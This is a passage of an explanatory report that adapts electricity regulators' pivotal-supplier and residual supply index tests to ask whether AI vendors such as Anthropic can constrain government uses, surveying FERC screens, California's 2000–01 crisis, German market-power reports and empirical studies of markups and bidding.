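# Pivotal-supplier and residual-supply tests of AI vendors' leverage over governments

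## What is a pivotal supplier, and why does market share miss one?

A pivotal supplier is a seller without which the remaining suppliers cannot meet demand. Electricity regulators look for such suppliers because a power company that buyers cannot do without can charge very high prices, even if it owns only a small part of the generating capacity. The tests remove one supplier, add up the remaining capacity, and compare the total with demand. The same method can be applied to companies that sell large AI models to governments, by checking whether the others could do a government job that one company declines. Nobody seems to have published an application of the electricity tests to AI vendors, so the adaptation in this report has no regulator's authority behind it.

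The question became practical in early 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would not let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department would accept no limits beyond the law. The effect of Anthropic's refusal depended largely on other companies. If no other developer could do the work, the department would have to give way, wait or go without, but if another was able and willing, Anthropic would lose a customer and the use it objected to would go ahead anyway.

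Officials want to measure this because they see dependence on one vendor as a danger. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts a podcast in which Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described when he became alarmed. After the US raid on Venezuela in January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the operation had used its AI, an inquiry Anthropic called routine. Michael began to wonder what would happen if the model refused in the middle of the next operation, with the department "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". By May the department had deals with eight developers, and Michael was promising that it would never again be "single-threaded" on one model (Defense One, 2026). The Pentagon also objected on constitutional grounds, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026)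 on 6 March that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

Other people want a vendor's refusal to constrain the government, because they see it as a check on the state. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March, Fortune (2026) put the number of signatures at nearly 900. The signatories urged their own employers to refuse the same two uses, and accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Their economic reasoning is sound, because one company's refusal constrains the government only if the others cannot or will not step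 in.

So the two camps need the same calculation, but Michael wants every vendor to be replaceable, while the letter's signatories want at least one company, or group of companies, whose refusal nobody else can make up for.

### Shares, concentration and the pivotal test

Market power is a seller's ability to profit by raising its price or withholding supply. (The pivotal test also applies to a company that refuses a use on principle and may well lose money by it, because the test depends on quantities, not motive.) Market power is hard to observe directly, so economists usually start from something easier to count.

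Market share, one seller's percentage of the total, is the easiest measure to count, but sales can be a misleading basis for it. A generator that uses its market power by holding back output sells less, so a share based on sales would make it look weaker just when it is using that power. For this reason, *Measuring Generator Market Power* (2012), from Alberta's electricity monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, treats capacity as the right basis for shares.

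Competition authorities summarize a market's concentration in one number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For example, the top three firms hold 90% of a market split 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%, and also of one split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, but the HHI is 2,800 in the first market and 4,200 in the second. US antitrust agencies in the early 2000s called a market concentrated when its HHI exceeded 1,800.

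Unlike those two numbers, the pivotal test accounts for demand. So does the residual supply index (RSI), a more informative related measure. The RSI is the supply left after removing one supplier, divided by demand.

RSI of a supplier = (total supply − that supplier's supply) ÷ demand

A supplier is pivotal if its residual supply index (RSI) is below 1, or 100%. The pivotal-supplier test gives only a yes or a no, while the RSI also shows how far the supplier is from that threshold. A supplier with an RSI of 1.02, for example, could become pivotal if a rival's plant broke down.

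A supplier's market share can stay the same while its pivotal status changes. If four suppliers can each deliver 30 units and demand is 100, each has 25% of capacity and is pivotal, because the other three can deliver only 90 units. If each can deliver 50 units with the same demand, each still has 25% of capacity, but none is pivotal, because the other three can deliver 150.

| | 30 units each | 50 units each |
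|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100 | 100 |
| Total supply | 120 | 200 |
| Share of each supplier | 25% | 25% |
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Supply left after removing one | 90 | 150 |
| RSI of each supplier | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Is each supplier pivotal? | Yes | No |

The two markets have the same shares and the same HHI, but they are very different for a buyer. In the 30-unit market, buyers must take at least 10 units from any given supplier, whatever it asks. As a share of demand, this minimum equals 1 minus the RSI. The *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (1999) from California ISO, the state's grid operator, calls it a firm's guaranteed minimum market share.

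The guarantee is worth money because it can let a supplier raise its revenue by selling less. Suppose competition would bring the price to $50 a unit and a legal cap limits it to $250. If all four suppliers compete, each sells 25 units and takes in $1,250. If one holds out for the cap while the other three sell all they have, the holdout sells only 10 units but takes in $2,500, twice as much. In the 50-unit market, the same tactic earns nothing because the other three can meet all of the demand.

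### Why electricity exposed the weakness of shares

There is a respectable theory behind the use of market shares. In the standard Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts to clear the market, a firm's markup follows a short formula:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = market share ÷ elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. A firm's markup, as a percentage of the price, is its market share divided by this elasticity. A firm with an 8% share therefore gets a markup of 4% if the elasticity is 2, but 80% if it is 0.1.

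In electricity markets, the denominator of that fraction is close to zero because demand barely responds to the wholesale price. Most households and businesses pay a fixed retail rate, so they have no reason to use less when the wholesale price jumps, and their utility has to buy the power at whatever price the market sets. Newbery (2008) pointed out in *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* that the formula then gives impossible results. With the concentration of some European markets and a plausible elasticity, it gives markups of perhaps 150 to 200% of the price, although a markup measured this way cannot exceed 100%.

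Supply in power markets is also inflexible. In an ordinary market, when one seller holds back, its rivals produce more or buyers draw on stocks. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, attributes power markets' swings between surplus and shortage to strict production limits, prohibitive storage costs and unresponsive demand. A power plant has a maximum output, and a new one cannot be built in time to cover a shortfall the same day. Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack (2002), in *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets*, stress that supply must also match demand at every moment or the system fails. A small shortfall can therefore black out many customers.

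Under those conditions, spare capacity matters more than the number of firms, and it changes by the hour while market shares stay the same. At four in the morning, a large generator's rivals may have plenty of idle plants. On a hot afternoon, those rivals are running at full capacity, and a much smaller company may own the last few hundred megawatts the grid needs.

### California, 2000–01

California opened a competitive wholesale electricity market in 1998, and it worked fairly smoothly for two years. Then spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) compared actual prices with an estimate of fully competitive prices and attributed 59% of the increase to market power. The rest came from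 higher production costs and from the higher earnings that low-cost plants would have made even under competition. Because retail rates were frozen, the utilities had to sell power for less than they paid for it, and one of them eventually declared bankruptcy.

California's electricity market had looked competitive on paper. The utilities had sold many of their plants to several buyers, and *Mitigating Market Power in Deregulated Electricity Markets* (Blumsack and Lave) put the resulting HHI at 664, far below the antitrust agencies' threshold of 1,800. The federal regulator, as a rule of thumb, treated a seller with less than a 20% share as harmless. In October 2001, Anjali Sheffrin of the California grid operator testified to the regulator that no supplier in the state had reached 20% under certain definitions of the market, but that suppliers with less than 10% had repeatedly been able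 to push up the price (*Critical Actions Necessary for Effective Market Monitoring*, 2001).

The HHI depends on how the market is defined. Perekhodtsev and colleagues counted only the capacity of fuel-burning plants, leaving out hydroelectric and nuclear stations, and got an HHI of 1,248 for the same state and period, which is nearly double 664 but still below the threshold.

In a single hour, a supplier with a small market share can be pivotal. *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index* (Sheffrin, 2002) gives figures for the peak hour of 2001, when demand was 45,197 megawatts and total supply was 47,155. The largest supplier held 3,683 megawatts, or about 8% of supply. Without it, 43,472 megawatts remained, less than demand, so the RSI was 0.96 and the supplier was pivotal.

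The peak hour of 2000 was tighter still, with an RSI of 0.86. Total supply in that hour was 47,443 megawatts against demand of 50,421, so by the definition every supplier was pivotal, even the smallest. Roach, in *Measuring Market Power in the U.S. Electricity Business*, objected to studies of California that conflated shortage with market power. In a shortage many suppliers can move the price, but the cause is the shortage and not any one company's control of capacity. This is a serious objection for a regulator deciding whom to penalise. It has less force where the only question is whether a buyer can manage without a given seller, because in a shortage the buyer cannot, whoever is to blame.

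The pivotal tests predate the California crisis, though people often trace them to it. The state's grid operator was calculating the residual supply index (RSI) in its report of June 1999, a year before prices soared. The crisis discredited the rule based on market share and spread the pivotal tests. On 20 November 2001 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets in the United States, adopted an interim screen based on whether a seller is pivotal, meaning that buyers need at least some of its capacity to meet peak demand. FERC's *Commission Announces New, Interim Generation Market Power Screen and Mitigation Policy* (2001) sets out the reasoning.

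Concentration figures can also overstate the risk to a buyer, who can be safer with a few sellers that have ample spare capacity than with many that have none. In the winter of 1998–99, California ISO compared the two indices hour by hour in its market for "upward regulation", standby capacity that the operator can use to raise output at short notice. The HHI was almost always high enough to signal trouble, even in many hours when supply without the largest bidder far exceeded what the operator needed.

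The pivotal test is not foolproof, because its result depends heavily on what one counts as supply. Alberta caps any one company's control of generating capacity at 30%, and its HHI had peaked at only 1,165. The province's Market Surveillance Administrator nevertheless found that the largest company was pivotal in 80% of the hours of 2011. When the monitor excluded generation that is not readily usable, the figure fell tenfold, and an analyst could defend either number. The monitor also warned that its figures measure the ability to move prices, which a company may have no incentive to use, for instance because it has already sold its output at a fixed price.

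A buyer can also be exposed when no single supplier is pivotal. Suppliers are jointly pivotal when demand would go unmet if they all withdrew. In the illustrative market, where four suppliers have 50 units each and demand is 100, any two can leave and the other two will just cover demand, but any three are jointly pivotal. Blumsack and Lave calculated that in California between June 2000 and June 2001, a single company was pivotal in 6% of hours, while a group of three or fewer was pivotal in about 40%.

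## How do electricity regulators calculate the tests?

Regulators who use the pivotal test disagree about which capacity to count, which hours to check and how many sellers to remove at once. These choices alone can determine whether a company passes.

### FERC's Supply Margin Assessment

A US power company needs FERC's permission to sell wholesale electricity at market prices instead of prices based on its costs. The commission used to apply its 20% rule of thumb to the company's own area and to each neighbouring one. The pivotal screen of November 2001, the Supply Margin Assessment, used a subtraction instead. FERC's *Order on Rehearing and Modifying Interim Generation Market Power Analysis* (2004) gives the calculation:

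supply margin = total supply − peak demand

A seller failed if its own capacity exceeded the supply margin. This is the same condition as an RSI below 1, because withdrawing more capacity than the margin leaves a shortfall. In the illustrative market with four suppliers of 30 units each and demand of 100, the margin is 20, so all four fail. With 50 units each, the margin is 100, and all four pass.

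The commission applied the test to the annual peak in each "control area", the territory in which one operator keeps generation and demand in balance. Supply included power that could be imported from neighbouring areas over the transmission lines. Three large utility groups, AEP, Entergy and Southern Companies, failed the test in their own control areas but passed it in neighbouring ones. As a remedy, the commission required them to offer their spare capacity at a regulated price, halfway between the seller's cost of generating a little more and the buyer's saving from generating a little less. The utilities protested, and within a month the commission had postponed the price rule.

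Their best argument was that the test treated all of a utility's plants as capacity it could withhold, although most of the output was for its native load, the local homes and businesses it was obliged to supply. Joe Pace, speaking for AEP, called any screen that ignored such obligations "fatally flawed". Other participants feared that deducting every plant that ever serves native load would hide real market power, because a utility uses the same plants for local customers at one hour and for outside sales at another.

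### Two screens that check each other

In April 2004 FERC sided largely with the utilities and began counting only uncommitted capacity. Its pivotal-supplier screen has three steps:

1. Uncommitted capacity = capacity owned or controlled + firm purchases − operating reserves − native load − long-term firm sales
2. Wholesale demand = annual peak demand − native load
3. Net uncommitted supply = all sellers' uncommitted capacity, including imports − wholesale demand

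A seller passes if its uncommitted capacity is less than the net uncommitted supply, and fails otherwise. Native load changes hourly, so the commission uses the average of the daily peaks in the month of the annual peak. The commission also tightened the import figure. The 2001 test had added up the maximum for each transmission line, although the lines could not all carry their maximum at once.

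An illustrative utility shows how much the change matters. It owns 8,400 megawatts and needs 7,800 for native load. Its rivals, imports included, have 2,400 megawatts and need 1,200 for theirs. Peak demand is 10,000 megawatts, of which 9,000 is native load. (The example ignores reserves.)

| | 2001 test | 2004 pivotal-supplier screen |
|---|---|---|
| Supply counted | 10,800 | 1,800 |
| Demand counted | 10,000 | 1,000 |
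| Surplus | 800 | 800 |
| Utility's capacity counted | 8,400 | 600 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Deducting native load reduces supply and demand by the same amount, so the surplus is the same in both columns. But the deduction leaves the utility with only 600 megawatts to compare with that surplus, so it passes the test easily even though it owns more than three-quarters of the supply.

The market-share screen divides the seller's uncommitted capacity by the total uncommitted capacity in the market for each of the four seasons. A seller fails if its share is 20% or more in any season. If the seasonal figures match those in the table, the utility has 600 of 1,800 megawatts, or 33%, and fails.

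The pivotal-supplier screen covers one seller acting alone at the tightest time of year. At quieter times, a large seller may be able to raise prices even though demand could be met without it, and it may find it easier to coordinate with rivals. The share screen is meant to detect both problems, but it would miss a small seller in a tight market, such as California's largest supplier in the peak hour of 2001. Conversely, the four suppliers with 50 units each pass the pivotal-supplier screen but fail the share screen because each has 25% of the market.

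FERC made the pair of screens permanent in June 2007 with Order 697. FERC's *Market-Based Rates for Wholesale Sales of Electric Energy, Capacity and Ancillary Services* (2008) upheld that rule on most points, including the 20% market-share threshold. Some companies had wanted 35%, a figure from the Justice Department's merger guidelines. FERC replied that five firms with 20% each produce an HHI of 2,000, above the guidelines' threshold of 1,800, and that unresponsive demand gives electricity sellers market power at lower shares than in other industries.

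### What happens after a failure

If a company fails either screen, FERC presumes that it has market power. The company can accept price limits based on its costs or try to rebut the presumption. It keeps charging market prices in the meantime, but may have to refund customers later.

The usual rebuttal is a fuller study called the Delivered Price Test. As FERC describes it, the company picks a market price for each of ten combinations of season and demand. It then counts the suppliers that could deliver power to the area for no more than 5% above that price, including transmission costs and within the limits of the lines. Finally, it recalculates whether it is pivotal, its market share and the HHI, for which the threshold is 2,500. This test is more accurate than the two screens mainly because its price limit excludes rivals' plants that are too expensive to compete, which the screens count.

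Southern objected that FERC had designed the screens to err on the side of suspicion, and so could not treat a failure as evidence. It wanted the screens used only to clear companies. FERC conceded that there would be false alarms, but answered that a wrongly suspected company can clear itself while it goes on trading, whereas the customers of a wrongly cleared company have no protection. That is a good answer, provided that someone does the fuller study. Anyone who borrows the screens without it will have no way to correct the false alarms.

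In July 2019 FERC relaxed the filing duty with Order 861, *Refinements to Horizontal Market Power Analysis for Sellers*. Much of the United States has an independent grid operator that runs the wholesale market and can limit suspicious bids. When companies in those markets failed a screen, FERC had usually let them keep charging market prices and relied on the operator's controls. In proposing the change, FERC cited its earlier view that this practice left the filings with little practical benefit.

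Sellers no longer have to file the screens in regions where the grid operator runs monitored markets for energy, supporting services such as reserves, and capacity (payments to keep plants available). California and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, have no such capacity market, so companies there must still file if they want to sell capacity at market prices, but not if they sell only energy and supporting services.

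The American Antitrust Institute and two utility associations complained that anyone challenging a seller would now have to prove market power from scratch. FERC replied that enough data remained available and that the courts had never required these particular screens. The commission can still demand an analysis from any seller at any time.

### Adding contracted output back

Deducting obligations from both sides is one way to allow for them. Newbery gives a version of the RSI that leaves demand whole and adds the supplier's contracted output to what its rivals can deliver:

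RSI of a supplier = (rivals' capacity + the supplier's contracted output) ÷ demand

Committed supply is supply that a seller has promised or handed over and cannot withdraw, including contracted output. If the utility in the table had sold its 7,800 megawatts under contract, its RSI would be (2,400 + 7,800) ÷ 10,000, or 1.02, compared with 0.24 without the adjustment for contracts. FERC's method, written as a ratio, gives 1,200 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2. Both adjusted calculations leave 200 megawatts to spare, and they always agree on whether a supplier is pivotal if they count the same obligations. The ratios differ because FERC divides by a smaller demand, so RSIs from the two methods are not comparable.

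The adjustment follows from what a supplier can gain by raising the price. Suppose that its rivals are producing all they can. Its profit is then:

profit = market price × (output − contracted output) + contract price × contracted output − cost

A higher market price increases only the first term. If the supplier chooses the output that maximises its profit, its markup is:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = (output − contracted output) ÷ (demand × elasticity)

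Since the rivals have nothing more to give, the supplier's output equals demand minus their capacity. Substituting that into the formula gives:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = (1 − RSI) ÷ elasticity

This is the Cournot formula with 1 − RSI in place of market share. In the example 30-unit market, a holdout that had already sold its 10 indispensable units at a fixed price would have an RSI of 1.0, and it would gain nothing from the higher market price.

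Contracts can cover a large part of a supplier's output. In Newbery's model of firms that choose how much to sell in advance, each of *n* large firms contracts a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of its output, which is half for two firms and 80% for five. An analyst who ignores contracts may therefore find far too many pivotal suppliers, but counting them requires assuming that the supplier will honor them.

### California's margin of safety

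Most market monitors treat an RSI below 110% as a warning, according to Newbery. The extra 10% provides a minimal reserve for when plants break down. Below 110%, the risk of blackouts rises sharply.

A single bad hour does not make a market uncompetitive, so analysts also need a limit on how often the RSI may be low. A rule of thumb associated with California's grid operator is that the RSI should not fall below 110% in more than 5% of the hours in a year, or 438 hours. Some large European companies were once well over this limit. Newbery reports figures from a European Commission inquiry published in 2007, in which the two largest German generators were below 110% in more than 55% of hours, two Spanish companies in more than 40%, and the largest Dutch company in about 20%.

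### Removing three suppliers at once

PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region, and its Californian counterpart use a stricter version that removes three suppliers together. They are the two largest and the one under test:

three-supplier RSI = (total supply − the two largest suppliers − the supplier under test) ÷ demand

If the supplier under test is itself one of the two largest, the third-largest makes up the group. In the illustrative market with four suppliers of 50 units and demand of 100, the result depends entirely on how many suppliers leave:

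| Suppliers removed | Supply left | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| One | 150 | 1.5 |
| Two | 100 | 1.0 |
| Three | 50 | 0.5 |

Every supplier therefore fails the three-supplier test. Four equal suppliers would pass only if each had at least 100 units, enough to serve the whole market alone.

*System Market Power Mitigation* (Angelidis, 2020), a draft design for California's real-time market, shows how an operator could automate the test. The software first groups companies under common ownership. It then ranks the groups by how much output each could withhold beyond the needs of its own customers, and assumes that the top three supply as little as they can while everyone else supplies as much as they can. It counts only the output each plant can reach in the time available, so a slow plant adds little to a fifteen-minute market even if it has plenty of idle capacity.

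If the RSI is below 1, the operator needs at least one of the three suppliers, and the software can cut the pivotal suppliers' bids to a reference level without having to find any agreement among them. The software then replaces the third supplier with the fourth-ranked one and repeats the calculation, then does the same with the fifth, and so on until the RSI reaches at least 1.

This procedure can label a very small supplier pivotal. If the market cannot meet demand without its two largest suppliers, any third company tested with them fails, even one with a single megawatt. The result is useful to an operator that wants to prevent several sellers from exploiting a shortage, but it is weak evidence of the small company's leverage if the other two keep supplying.

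### California's results for 2018

California's grid operator, CAISO, tested every hour of 2018 with one, two and three suppliers removed, because its market monitor had found about 325 uncompetitive hours in 2017 and projected about 500 for 2018. The RSI fell below 1 in 6 hours with one supplier removed, 20 hours with two and 55 hours with three, which is less than 1% of the year (CAISO, 2019).

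The answer also changed with the definitions of supply and demand:

| Supply and demand counted | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bids; no exports or transmission losses in demand | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| All bids; exports added to demand | 5 | 15 | 41 |
| All bids; exports and losses added (the operator's preferred case) | 6 | 20 | 55 |
| Only output reachable under the market's schedule; exports and losses added | 8 | 31 | 98 |

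The exports here are those that companies had scheduled regardless of price. Across all the combinations CAISO tried, the count ranged from zero to nearly every hour of the year.

Much of the dispute with the monitor was about plants that the market's schedule had left idle or running at low output. The monitor counted only the output those plants could reach from their scheduled position, while the operator counted everything they had offered, because it could have drawn up a different schedule and started them. The operator has the better case for a test of whether others could step in, as long as it would have known in time that it needed those plants.

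Its other main choice, including virtual bids, is harder to defend. These are offers from traders with no power plant behind them. It counted them on the grounds that market participants expect real plants to replace them later or expect the power not to be needed. The monitor left them out. A virtual bid cannot physically meet demand if no real plant replaces it.

Both agreed not to test net buyers, companies that buy more power than they sell, because a higher price would cost them money. Their plants still count as supply. The exemption is based on motive, which makes sense for a test about prices. On the peak day, 24 July 2018, some of these net buyers were the largest suppliers in the market. When the test includes them, the largest single supplier was pivotal for most of the day under some measures of demand.

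### Germany's presumption of dominance

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, uses the hourly RSI to assess whether a company dominates the market. It treats being pivotal in more than 5% of the year's hours as an indication of dominance. The Californian rule of thumb also uses 5%, but it counts hours in which the reserve is thin as well as those in which the company is indispensable.

The Bundeskartellamt published its sixth market power report on 19 February 2026, covering May 2024 to April 2025. *Marktmacht großer Stromerzeuger deutlich gestiegen* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that RWE was clearly above the 5% threshold, LEAG was also above it, and EnBW was just below. According to the Bundeskartellamt, RWE also exceeded the threshold in the previous report, though in fewer hours than the year before.

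Germany's temporary arrangements for reserve plants expired in early 2024 and more coal plants closed. This made the remaining plants "increasingly crucial for meeting demand", according to Reuters' *Growing clout of top suppliers poses risks to German power market*, even though the companies had not suddenly grown. Germany needed imports to meet its demand in about 23% of hours.

The report does not formally find any company dominant, because the office can do that only in an individual case. The presumption matters because, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, German law forbids only dominant companies to withhold capacity. A company above the threshold can therefore expect closer scrutiny when prices jump. Pappelbaum reports that investigators of the price spikes in November and December 2024 found no sign of abusive withholding and attributed the spikes to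 the shortage of power plants.

New plants should make existing suppliers less indispensable, but the effect depends on who owns them. The head of the cartel office wanted to limit each bidder to 10% of the capacity in the government's auctions. On 3 November 2026 the network regulator awarded eleven new gas plants, ten of them to RWE and LEAG, according to *Marktmacht am Strommarkt*, a parliamentary question from the Left party (Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues, 2026). A company's new plant doesn't raise its own RSI, because the test removes all of that company's plants. RWE and LEAG's new plants can make each company less indispensable to the other's customers, but not if both companies withhold power.

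## How well do the tests predict the use of market power?

A pivotal supplier can raise the price, but it has an incentive to do so only if it would earn more at the higher price. The RSI measures ability when it counts all of a supplier's capacity as output it could withhold. Adding back contracted output brings the index closer to measuring incentive.

With enough contracts, a supplier can lose money by withholding. In the illustrative market with four suppliers of 30 units each, the holdout took in $2,500 by selling only 10 units at the $250 cap. Suppose it had already promised customers 25 units at $50. If it produced only 10, it would have to buy the other 15 at $250. It would collect $1,250 and pay out $3,750, losing $2,500 before the cost of running its plants. It would be as able to raise the price as before, because its rivals still could not meet demand without it, but it would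 have no reason to do so.

### The markup that theory predicts

Newbery's formula, (1 − RSI) ÷ elasticity, gives the markup at which holding back one more unit would no longer increase the company's profit. The company loses the profit on that unit but gets a higher price on all the uncontracted output it still sells. If the elasticity is low, the price has to rise a lot before buyers give up one unit, so the gain is large. With an elasticity of 0.25, an RSI of 0.95 implies a markup of 20% of the price, and an RSI of 0.9 implies 40%.

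This result assumes that only one company has market power and that its rivals run at full capacity whatever it does. It also assumes that the area is isolated or has fixed imports, and that the company knows how demand will respond and maximises its profit in that hour, without worrying about regulators or new competitors. The formula also fails at low values of the RSI. With the same elasticity of 0.25, an RSI of 0.7 would imply a markup of 120% of the price, which is impossible unless costs are negative. In practice, the price would hit a cap first, or buyers would start to respond more strongly.

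When there are several large companies, contracts matter even more. In Newbery's model of equal firms that choose how much to sell in advance, contracting reduces market power as much as squaring the number of firms would, so five firms price like twenty-five. If the firms differ in size and cost, the straight-line relationship between markup and RSI disappears. Newbery could restore it only by calculating the index on the demand not met by imports and plants already running at full capacity.

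The one-company formula makes a prediction that can be checked against data. Markups plotted against the RSI should lie on a straight line that reaches zero at an RSI of 1. The line's constant (the markup at an RSI of zero) and the size of its downward slope should both equal 1 divided by the elasticity.

### Prices in California and Europe

Sheffrin plotted markups in California against the RSI, using the grid operator's data on contracts. Newbery reproduces the plot as evidence that the index might be a useful indicator of the ability to raise prices. The plot alone cannot show how much of a high markup comes from market power, because the RSI also falls when the whole system is short of supply.

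The European Commission's inquiry produced a much larger test. *Modelling EU Electricity Market Competition Using the Residual Supply Index*, by Swinand, Scully and colleagues, describes how consultants at London Economics and Global Energy Decisions analysed hourly output and plant data that the Commission had collected for 2003 to 2005. The consultants simulated the cheapest way to meet demand in each hour, took the cost of the last plant needed as the marginal cost, and compared it with the power exchange price. They then estimated how the markup varied with each large company's RSI.

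The table gives their results for the markup as a share of the price. The elasticities and predicted markups follow from their slopes and constants.

| Country (companies) | Slope, sign dropped | Constant | Implied elasticity | Predicted markup at an RSI of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (2) | 3.5 | 3.9–4.0 | 0.28 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Britain (4) | 0.7 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.4–1.5 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Germany (4) | 2.6–3.6 | 3.4–3.6 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.1–0.8 |
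| Netherlands (2) | 37–46 | 41–48 | 0.02–0.03 | 1.8–4.1 |

In every country markups were higher when the RSI was lower, and the slope was close to the constant, as the theory predicts. For one German company the slope was 3.13 and the constant 3.56, so its markup was on average higher by about 31% of the price when its RSI was 1.0 than when it was 1.1. The slope implies an elasticity of about 0.3, close to the 0.23 that other researchers estimated for Scandinavian households after a drought pushed up prices in 2002.

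The fit was much worse for individual hours. Newbery notes that the RSI accounted for only 2% of the variation in the German markup (the R²). The relationship was still highly significant, but three years contain more than 26,000 hours, and with that much data even a weak relationship will be statistically significant. The fit improved when Swinand and colleagues measured the markup as a share of cost instead of price. The R² was then 11 to 15% for the German companies, about 20% for the British and about 35% for the Spanish. Part of the difference may come from hours when the price was close to zero, because dividing by a tiny price produces very large negative markups.

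The Dutch results cast doubt on the method. The Netherlands had only one company with a low RSI for much of the time, so it should have suited Newbery's formula best, but the fitted line predicts markups above 100% of the price at an RSI of 1. The simulated Dutch costs also look wrong, since they were above the average price in 2004 and 2005, and generators are unlikely to have sold at a loss for two years. The British slope implies that buyers respond far more to price than they do in most electricity markets, although Swinand and colleagues suggest that the figure may describe the demand left for one company rather than total demand.

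### Market power or just shortage?

Arnedillo (2011), of the consultancy NERA, argued that the RSI's apparent predictive power may have come from analytical and modelling errors, and that the evidence suggested the index was irrelevant to markups. He was criticising the version of the study published the previous November, in which Swinand, Scully and colleagues (2010) reported that the RSI remained significant even after they allowed for scarcity and other influences.

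Allowing for scarcity is difficult because it is built into the index. If no output is under contract, the definition of the RSI can be rearranged as follows:

RSI = 1 + (spare capacity ÷ demand) − (the supplier's capacity ÷ demand)

When demand rises on a cold evening, the RSI falls for every company, and prices may rise simply because the next plant in line is expensive to run. Swinand and colleagues therefore added spare capacity (total supply minus demand) to their model as a separate variable, along with fuel costs, the season, the time of day and the RSIs of the two largest companies together.

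The RSI predicted markups well in some countries and badly in others. In Spain, with the second company's RSI held at 1, a fall of 0.1 in the largest company's RSI added about 4 percentage points to the markup over cost, compared with 12 to 14 in the simple model. In Britain, the same calculation gave about 17 points, compared with 9 in the simple model. In the Netherlands, it gave almost nothing. In Germany, the largest company's RSI had no statistically significant effect, and the second company's had a significant effect in the wrong direction, with higher markups when the company was less indispensable.

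So Arnedillo's conclusion looks too strong for Spain and Britain, but he has a good case on Germany. The two German companies' RSIs rise and fall together with spare capacity, which makes it very hard to separate their effects in a regression. The European data support using the RSI to identify the hours and companies that deserve a closer look, but not to forecast the price in a given hour.

### What generators offered

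Offers are better evidence than prices because they show what each company tried to do. McRae and Wolak (2009), in *How Do Firms Exercise Unilateral Market Power?*, had data on every offer in New Zealand's wholesale electricity market for each half-hour from January 2001 to June 2007. They studied the four largest companies, which had about 90% of the country's capacity. Three of the four were state-owned.

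McRae and Wolak used the offers to calculate how much each company could move the price, without assuming an elasticity. At each price, they subtracted the quantity rivals had offered from total demand to get the quantity the company could sell. In one busy half-hour in February 2006, a company sold 1,500 megawatts at NZ$120 a megawatt-hour. Had it sold 15% less, the price would have risen by 108%, to NZ$250, and its revenue for the half-hour would have risen from NZ$90,000 to NZ$158,750. Their measure of ability is the percentage rise in price divided by the percentage cut in quantity, here 7.2.

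The measure of incentive also accounts for the power a company has already sold at fixed prices. This makes a large difference in New Zealand, where the generators also sell electricity to households and businesses. Each generator had some half-hours in which it owed its retail customers more power than it was selling in the wholesale market, so a high wholesale price would have hurt it. A company in that position may be pivotal if one counts only its capacity, but not if one also counts its fixed-price commitments.

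After allowing for fuel prices and other influences on cost, McRae and Wolak found that all four companies asked for higher prices when they had more ability or more incentive to raise them. A company with the ability but no incentive might not use it, and a company with large commitments could gain by lowering its offers to bring the price down. McRae and Wolak also found strong evidence against the hypothesis that the companies behaved as if they had no influence on the price.

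Other economists dispute this interpretation. *Critique of Wolaks Evaluation of the NZ Electricity Market* (Jackson and Hogan, 2011) reports that Wolak, in a related report to New Zealand's Commerce Commission, put the overcharging at NZ$4.3 billion over seven years. Evans and Guthrie (2012) concluded that the report's methods do not imply that any company had unilateral market power. New Zealand's heavy dependence on hydroelectric dams, which supply more than 99% of the South Island's output, is one reason for caution. The real cost of using stored water is what it could have earned later, which nobody can observe directly. When lakes are low, a high offer may be an attempt to save water. The NZ$4.3 billion total depends on an estimate of what prices would have been under competition, so it is less secure than the finding that offers rose and fell with the companies' ability and incentive.

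Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden costs because the experimenters set the costs. Brandts, Reynolds and Schram (2011), in *Pivotal Suppliers and Market Power in Experimental Supply Function Competition*, ran markets in which sellers stated how much they would supply at each price, much as generators do. Some treatments changed the pattern of demand. Others changed the total capacity, or how evenly the sellers shared it, so that sellers were pivotal in some conditions and not in others. Pivotal sellers used their market power. When the researchers compared the results with several theories of bidding, behaviour was consistent with the one that allows a range of outcomes and inconsistent with the versions that predict a single outcome. The experiment gives good evidence that being pivotal leads to higher prices, but theory still can't predict exactly how high they will go.

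Bids in California's electricity market show that the owner's incentives matter a lot. Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues (2013), in *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test*, examined bids from August to December 2012 in places where congested transmission lines could give local generators market power. They counted how often a bid exceeded 120% of the grid operator's reference level, which is 10% above the estimated running cost. The three largest suppliers on a line made such high bids much more often than smaller ones. But most of that gap disappeared in a comparison of independent generators alone, which excluded plants controlled by utilities.

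The results of the pivotal test itself were only weakly related to high bids. The largest suppliers were about 5% more likely to bid high in hours when a line failed the two-supplier test than in the larger set of hours when it failed the three-supplier test. The authors did not check whether this difference was statistically significant. The operator automatically cut high bids when a line failed the three-supplier test, so suppliers had less reason to make them in those hours, and this may have hidden a stronger relationship.

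### Why a pass can overstate competition

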